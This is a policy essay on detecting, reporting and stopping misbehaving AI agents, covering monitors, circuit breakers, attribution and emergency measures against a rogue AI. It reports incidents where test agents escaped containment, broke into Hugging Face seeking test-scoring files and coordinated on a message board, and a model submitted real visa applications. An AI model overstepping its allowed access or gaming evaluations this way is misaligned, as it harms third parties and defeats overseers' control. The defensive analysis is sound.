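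*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Two concern detection: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. The agencies also advise companies to map the places where agents could leave files or messages for later, to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings, and to test their controls with both humans and AI systems before relying on them.

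Poor visibility can also make the response worse. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary detection methods are inadequate for AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders may then be unable to tell how far an incident extends, and suspend far more than they need to, as some NHS trusts probably did during WannaCry. A monitor that showed which machines an agent had and had not touched would reduce harm even if it did not stop the agent.

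Speed matters as well as accuracy. If staff review an agent's records once a day, they see a harmful action 12 hours after it happens, on average. The attack on Hugging Face spread widely in under 13 hours, so a daily review could have found it too late to keep it small.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is often well worth checking, even though someone who dismissed every alarm from the first detector would be right 99% of the time. If a check costs $200 in staff time and catching a real event early saves $1 million, the average benefit of checking is $10,000.

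Staff who get too many false alarms start ignoring alarms, so they can find more real events with a less sensitive detector that raises fewer false ones. If a detector catches 99% of real events but staff investigate only half its alarms, they find about 50% of the events. If another catches 90% with far fewer false alarms, and staff investigate 95% of its alarms, they find about 86%. Managers who compare only the detectors' sensitivity will choose the first, even though staff find fewer events with it.

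Institutions can also test their staff by occasionally simulating an intrusion and measuring how many people notice and how long they take. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that include detection and reporting. Drills are the only practice staff will get for an event that happens once a century. Hawaii's false missile alert began when an officer mistook a drill for a real attack, so someone must be able to confirm within seconds that an event is a drill. Staff who have had many drills may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a real intrusion is another drill.

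An alarm that someone believes must still reach a person with the power to act, and it can get lost on the way, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails did. Suppose a worry passes from an engineer to an on-call manager, then to a head of security and then to an executive, with an 80% chance at each handover that the next person understands it and passes it on. It then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of reaching the executive. A second, independent route of the same length raises this to 76%. A single direct call to the executive has an 80% chance, better than both long routes together, but an executive who receives every worry will soon suffer from alarm fatigue too.

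In the Hugging Face case, the problem was mostly that different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. Johnson reports that under the new guidance, executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. That should help with restarts, which can wait until executives have been briefed. But a pause is often too urgent to wait for that, so on-call staff need permission to order one without finding an executive first.

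Clear definitions would also make staff less dependent on one person's judgment. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Under these definitions, the forbidden messages that OpenAI's team saw around 26 May would probably have been an incident on their own, 46 days before the break-in.

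The definition is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. It counts an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as acting on instructions, so a hijacking is not primarily a control incident. But responders usually cannot tell a hijacked agent from a misaligned one until they have investigated, so they would do better to raise the alarm first and classify the case later. The agencies also tell companies to set up their own severity scores but list such scores as an area for future work, so two companies might rate the same event very differently.

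Governments need a similar trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI adequately. Officials can't observe inadequate oversight directly, so a protocol would have to start from something they can see, such as a developer that cannot account for its agents' activity or an intrusion that has spread to a second organisation. Without such a trigger, officials may spend the first hours debating whether they are in a crisis, as they did in the European exercises.

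### Telling an AI system from a hostile state

An army or a ministry that finds an intruder needs to know who sent it. Signs that the intruder is an AI are of limited use, because states can use AI agents too. Suppose investigators start out 80% sure that a rival state is responsible and think there is a 20% chance that an agent acted on its own. They then find that the intruder worked at machine speed. If that is true of 90% of intrusions by unsupervised agents and 60% of intrusions by states, the chance that the state is guilty is

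(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 73%

The discovery has barely changed the probability that the state is guilty, but a developer's records can change it much more. Suppose that in half of the cases where an agent acted on its own, the developer finds records showing this in time, and that such records turn up in only one in 1,000 cases where a state was responsible. Finding the records would then lower the probability that the state is guilty from 80% to below 1%, and not finding them would raise it to 89%. A developer that searches its records slowly, or doesn't disclose what it finds, therefore makes an innocent state look guiltier. All these numbers are invented, but a developer's silence has this effect whenever investigators expect developers to come forward.

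Investigators need records that show both which agent carried out an intrusion and whether a person ordered it. Login details, times and network addresses can link the intrusion to a particular company's agent, and OpenAI and Hugging Face matched stolen credentials in this way. Only the agent's instructions can show whether someone ordered the intrusion, because a foreign intelligence service could rent the same agent as anyone else. If investigators only identify the agent, a rival state could pass off its own attack as the AI's.

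The intruder's targets give some indication of whether it is an AI agent or a spy. The agents at Hugging Face mainly looked for information on how a test was scored, which would be an odd priority for a spy. But an agent looking for a shortcut through a health database or a military network would seek the same files as a spy, and misidentifying the intruder there would do the most damage.

For some intrusions, no developer has any records to search. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Investigators of such a worm would have to rely on what it left on the victims' machines. Its mistakes might help them, but they would learn little about who released it from the model it used.

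### Who has to be told, and when

Three of the ten American practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also advise developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One practice does address affected parties, but the agencies wrote mainly for the companies that train and test agents, and the advice is voluntary. A hospital that finds a strange intruder in its network learns little from it about what to do. To use the reporting channel, a victim must also know which developer to contact, and Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. A single contact point that passed a victim's evidence to every major developer at once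 would have served Hugging Face better.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies have so far decided for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents, and that governments are demanding change. Some companies do report harmless cases. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

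The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

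State and European rules set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

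All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to discover it. OpenAI found the stolen credentials on or soon after 19 July and announced its role on 21 July, within 72 hours but not necessarily within 24. But the attack had begun on 11 July. A developer might also not have to report an intrusion that alarmed an army but hurt no one, because the California law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

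The reports also go to the regulator that made the rule, not necessarily to the victim. A prompt report to California about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not have reached officials in Canberra. And a government deciding how to respond to an unexplained attack on its military network may have only a few hours, rather than 72. To help in time, developers would need a duty to search their records and answer whenever a victim's government asks, day or night, even if they haven't finished their own investigation.

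Deadlines for the largest developers also don't cover many of the people who run agents. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and they call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. When an agent runs on a downloaded model, the first person able to report trouble may be the victim or the agent's user, who might not notice it.

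## How to stop it without adding to the harm

Whoever first notices signs that an agent is misbehaving has to decide whether to stop something, often before knowing whether the alarm is real. A careless stop can do more harm than the agent. When Knight Capital tried to repair its faulty trading system in 2012, it spread the fault to seven more servers.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping is worthwhile when

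p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If a pause costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, a 0.5% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify it. Alarms from the single detector described earlier have a 1% chance of being real, so they justify the pause. Pausing for all 10,099 of them would cost about $50 billion and prevent about $99 billion of harm.

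H includes only the harm that the stop would prevent. If half the damage has already happened, or the stop works only half the time, the alarm needs a 1% chance of being real. If both are true, it needs 2%.

A pause that is easy to undo can be very cheap. If the $5 million is the cost of pausing for a full day and builds up evenly, pausing for 20 minutes to check the alarm costs about $70,000. Checking before pausing avoids that cost when the alarm is false, but lets a real incident continue for another 20 minutes. If 10% of the harm happens in that time, waiting costs an average of $1 million per alarm (1% of $100 million), so pausing first is much better.

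If restarting takes a day, however, every false alarm costs the full $5 million, and checking first is better unless about half the harm would happen during the check. A faster restart therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker alarms.

Retaliation is different because nobody can undo it, and most of the harm it does comes from false alarms. Suppose a retaliatory strike would save a million lives if the attack were real and kill a million people if it were not. Over 100 alarms, each with a 1% chance of being real, a government that struck every time would on average save a million people and kill 99 million. Even a million lives saved is a generous estimate, since a strike can't stop missiles already in the air. A 1% chance of attack therefore can't justify a strike, though it can justify closing an exchange for 20 minutes or sending someone to check a second sensor.

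### What each institution should do when in doubt

Switching something off is safe only if nobody depends on it. After the earthquake of March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically, as designed. But they still needed cooling, and three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled the backup power.

Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect by default if it fails or an attacker compromises it. That is sensible for an AI system's access to the outside world, but an institution using the AI may need the opposite default for its own equipment.

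| Institution | What to stop when in doubt | What must continue |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Trading, for minutes | Payments, price information and the ability to cancel orders |
| Hospital | AI agents and connections to outside networks | Bedside equipment, phones and a separate copy of patients' records |
| Power grid | Changes by AI systems, with a return to tested settings | Generation, the balance of supply and demand, and ordinary protection |
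| Missile force | Any launch, and any rise in alert based on one source | Sensors, communications and contact with the other side |

A power grid is the hardest case because it cannot be shut off safely. Automatic disconnection is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of a circuit breaker, but in the Iberian blackout it also helped the failure spread. Grid operators therefore need a way to remove an AI controller while leaving the power plants connected.

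The safe default for a missile force is to do nothing irreversible. If officers lose contact with a radar or a leader, they should repair the connection. If the force instead treats silence as a sign of attack, as the Soviet Perimeter system partly did, a communications fault becomes a reason to launch.

### What trading halts have shown

Markets provide the best evidence on automatic brakes because exchanges have used them many times. The five-second pause in 2010 may have helped end the flash crash. Afterwards, American regulators introduced five-minute pauses for any share or fund whose price moved outside a set range.

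On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese share prices, these pauses interfered with one another. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold many shares. With many shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Pausing one part of a linked system can deprive other parts of information they need. The same problem could arise if an AI agent keeps acting on data from a paused agent.

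China's circuit breaker failed more clearly. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index hit the 7% limit about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it took about two minutes, and the market closed after roughly a quarter of an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

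Traders may have rushed to sell before the market closed, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund would lose 0.5% of its investment by selling immediately at a poor price, but 3% if the market closed and it could not sell until the next day. It should sell immediately if the chance of a closure is above 17%. As the index falls toward the limit that triggers a closure, selling becomes the better choice for more funds, and their sales push the index down further. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost the fund 0.3%, the fund would lose less by waiting than by selling immediately.

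China's rule left only two percentage points between the short pause and the day-long closure, so traders who returned after the pause had little time to trade before the market closed. The American market-wide rule pauses trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after 13%, and closes the market only after 20%. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and prices didn't reach the 13% level on any of them. An industry working group concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group wasn't neutral, because its members included the exchanges that run the system. Central banks were also intervening heavily that month, which may have helped calm the market.

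Research gives some support to the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who expect a halt can sell earlier and so make it more likely. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found signs of this in New York on 27 October 1997, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after a first halt ended. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied pauses in single shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a reasonable price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading cost more.

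The evidence favours short pauses, wide gaps between the levels that trigger them, and simultaneous pauses for parts that depend on each other. It is less clear whether a pause calms anyone. AI agents might also hurry if they expected a halt, since GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in war games with a deadline. However, nobody seems to have tested agents with a circuit breaker.

### Brakes for AI agents

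In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI agents with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Much of their more detailed advice would make it faster or less disruptive to stop an agent.

Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Staff can then cut off one agent without disabling the rest. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. If credentials last 15 minutes, a forgotten agent loses its access within that time. Systems also need to check an agent's permission at every request. If they check only when the agent starts, cancelling its permission may have no effect until it restarts.

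Rate limits give people time to react. If staff need 40 minutes to notice a fault, an agent limited to one change a minute will have made 40 changes by then. One that makes 1,000 a minute will have made 40,000, and staff may have to examine all of them.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that staff can return to one that worked. They also recommend that a person approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent might misjudge this. If the shared storage in Gray Swan's test had kept deleted files for a week, the other team could have recovered the file that the agent deleted.

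Asking for approval too often makes each approval less useful. An employee who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If 2% of the actions are hard to reverse and only those need approval, the employee has 24 minutes for each of the 20.

The agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This is a good default for most office work, but stopping could be dangerous if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records or switching a power line. Designers should divide such work into steps that the agent can either finish or undo, so that it can always stop safely.

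An organisation also needs a fallback that works without the agent, and staff who have practised using it. For example, a hospital could run one ward for a day without its AI scheduling system to find out which phone numbers and paper forms are missing.

The guidance makes many recommendations but includes no measurements of how well each one works. The agencies say that gaps in current testing methods can make it nearly impossible to confirm that an agent is secure.

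### Who may stop an agent, and when it may restart

A way to stop an AI system is of little use if staff first have to find out who may use it. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that a 90-day FBI campaign is urging companies to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. Deciding this beforehand matters most in places like hospitals, where the technician who sees an intrusion is usually not responsible for the patients.

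Deciding to stop a system takes longer when more people must agree. Suppose each of two managers has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the other. The chance of getting a decision in that time is 96% if either can order a stop, but 64% if both must agree. One person should therefore be able to order a short pause, while a long shutdown that could endanger patients should usually need two.

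Johnson reports that American agencies want AI companies to write "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or test offline. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and enforcing those responses automatically where possible. At OpenAI, a rule to end any test after forbidden internet access could have stopped the agents in May or June 2026 without relying on the judgment of on-call staff.

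Responders also have to preserve evidence, which the three agencies treat separately from shutting down the activity. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, it erased the agents' message board. Copying the board first would have preserved a record of how the agents were cooperating. If copying would take hours while an agent continues to do harm, responders should cut off the agent's access first, then copy the data before rebuilding anything.

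For recovery, the agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing the damage without fixing its cause, and agents soon reached the internet again.

Restarting a few systems first reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fault remains and that it could do $1 billion of harm across all systems. The expected harm from restarting everything is $50 million. If harm is proportional to the number of systems, the expected harm from restarting 1% of them is $500,000. This approach works only if the fault appears quickly, and it does little against an agent that stays inactive while few systems are running. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have checked that the threat is gone.

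The slow recovery after CrowdStrike's faulty update shows why a plan should also cover the order of repairs. A hospital needs to know which machines to repair first, where it keeps clean copies of its software, and how staff will receive instructions if email is down, as happened during both the Morris worm and WannaCry.

### Hotlines and accident agreements

If an agent's actions have alarmed another government, shutting it down may not end the danger. The two governments also need to exchange evidence quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the following year the two countries agreed to set up a direct link.

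In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union went further and promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles.

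These arrangements work only if the message reaches the right people and somebody answers. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 research rocket launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The nearest precedents for AI come from cybersecurity. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about serious cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, and to set up a phone line between the White House and the Kremlin for the same purpose. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about such incidents.

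As of late 2026, no public agreement appears to require a state to tell another when an AI system has acted without orders. The promise Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not accidents caused by AI. The 1971 agreement could apply if an agent interfered with a warning system, since it covers interference from any cause. But China is not a party to it, and the duty to report interference falls on the country that detects it, though the country where the agent's developer is based may know much more.

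An AI version could make that country's government responsible for getting a quick answer from the developer. A guilty state could forge the developer's records, so the victim would have more reason to trust them if they matched details it had never made public, such as the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case.

### Emergency measures for a system that has spread

Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, because the problem ends once the connection between systems is broken. Against a system that works to defeat its operators, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which stay in place until responders verify that the threat is gone.

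| Class | How much it disrupts | For accidents | For an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shutdown and required human checks | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and loss of computing power |
| 2 | Infrastructure on a very wide scale | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

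A partly capable system would mostly call for Class 0 measures, or Class 1 if it had spread. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to endanger billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control, and thinks they generally shouldn't be triggered automatically because a false alarm would be so destructive.

He proposes using a class of measures once the incident's damage exceeds roughly what the measures themselves would cause. This keeps responses proportionate, but past damage is a poor guide to how much damage a stop would prevent. Suppose a network shutdown costs $10 billion. There is no reason to order it for an incident that has already done $10 billion of damage and is ending, but there is for one that has done only $100 million and has a 20% chance of causing another $100 billion that the shutdown would prevent.

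The framework also requires responders to know whether the AI is resisting, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would tell. In the first hours, they can take steps that make sense whether or not it is resisting, such as isolating the affected systems, and delay the network shutdowns until they know more.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed three global options against a rogue AI that had already spread. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses disable electronics. The pulses could also disable power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. An American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites.

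Another option is to shut down the internet worldwide. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult, and even a partial one would cut off the people trying to respond. He also discusses specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher notes that a hunting AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it could also become hard to control.

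Options such as a global internet shutdown are meant for situations close to an AI takeover. Against a weaker system, they would almost certainly do more harm than they prevented. If a shutdown cost $100 billion and the alarm had a 1% chance of being real, the shutdown would be justified only if it prevented more than $10 trillion of harm when the alarm was real.

In a more modest proposal from 2025, Somani and colleagues ask developers to set rules for escalation, practise them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

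The American government's AI Action Plan similarly calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). Using existing plans helps because hospitals and emergency services already know whom to call.

China is also adapting an existing system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, Zhang and colleagues report. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into four severity levels and cover prevention, warning, response and recovery. But Chinese rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for models that reach dangerous capability levels.

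Governments would need legal power to order a stop if a company refused. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Blocking a model's release is different from stopping agents that are already running. An official who urgently needs to remove an agent from a hospital network would need a power that works within minutes and a developer who can be reached at any hour.

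### Needless stops, dependence and concentrated power

Frequent false alarms are tolerable if each one stops very little. The detector described earlier raises a false alarm about once every 14 months at a single site, so a 20-minute pause each time would hardly matter. But 10,000 sites using the same model would produce about one false alarm an hour. If every alarm stopped the model everywhere for a day, the model would almost never run. Responders should therefore stop one agent first, then one organisation's agents, and stop the model for all its users only if they have evidence that the problem is shared.

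Smaller shutdowns also depend on knowing how far an incident extends, so Japan AISI evaluates whether operators can both observe and contain an AI system.

Dependence on AI makes every stop more expensive. If an organisation relies on its agents so heavily that a pause costs $50 million instead of $5 million, pausing to prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile only when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real. Staff would then be right to ignore alarms with a 1% chance of being real, and would miss the few that were. A fallback that cut the cost back to $5 million would make those alarms worth acting on again. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for whole countries: leaders who know that food and power supplies can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to. He also thinks this resilience could deter an AI from trying to seize control, though it would not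 deter an agent that is only trying to finish a task.

Anyone who can stop AI services can also use that power to harm opponents. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet for five days during mass protests. A government could similarly claim a false AI emergency to justify cutting off its opponents, particularly once newspapers, courts and political parties depend on AI. Leaving the decision to companies doesn't remove the problem. A few developers can already cut off millions of users, and they have commercial reasons to stop too late or to favour some customers over others.

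Short time limits on emergency orders would make a false emergency harder to maintain, while still letting responders act immediately. A law could let one official order a 24-hour stop of a named system, require a court's approval to extend it, and make the government publish its reasons afterwards. But a court that has to judge technical evidence within a day may trust the officials who ask for the extension, so it would need its own experts and access to the developer's records.
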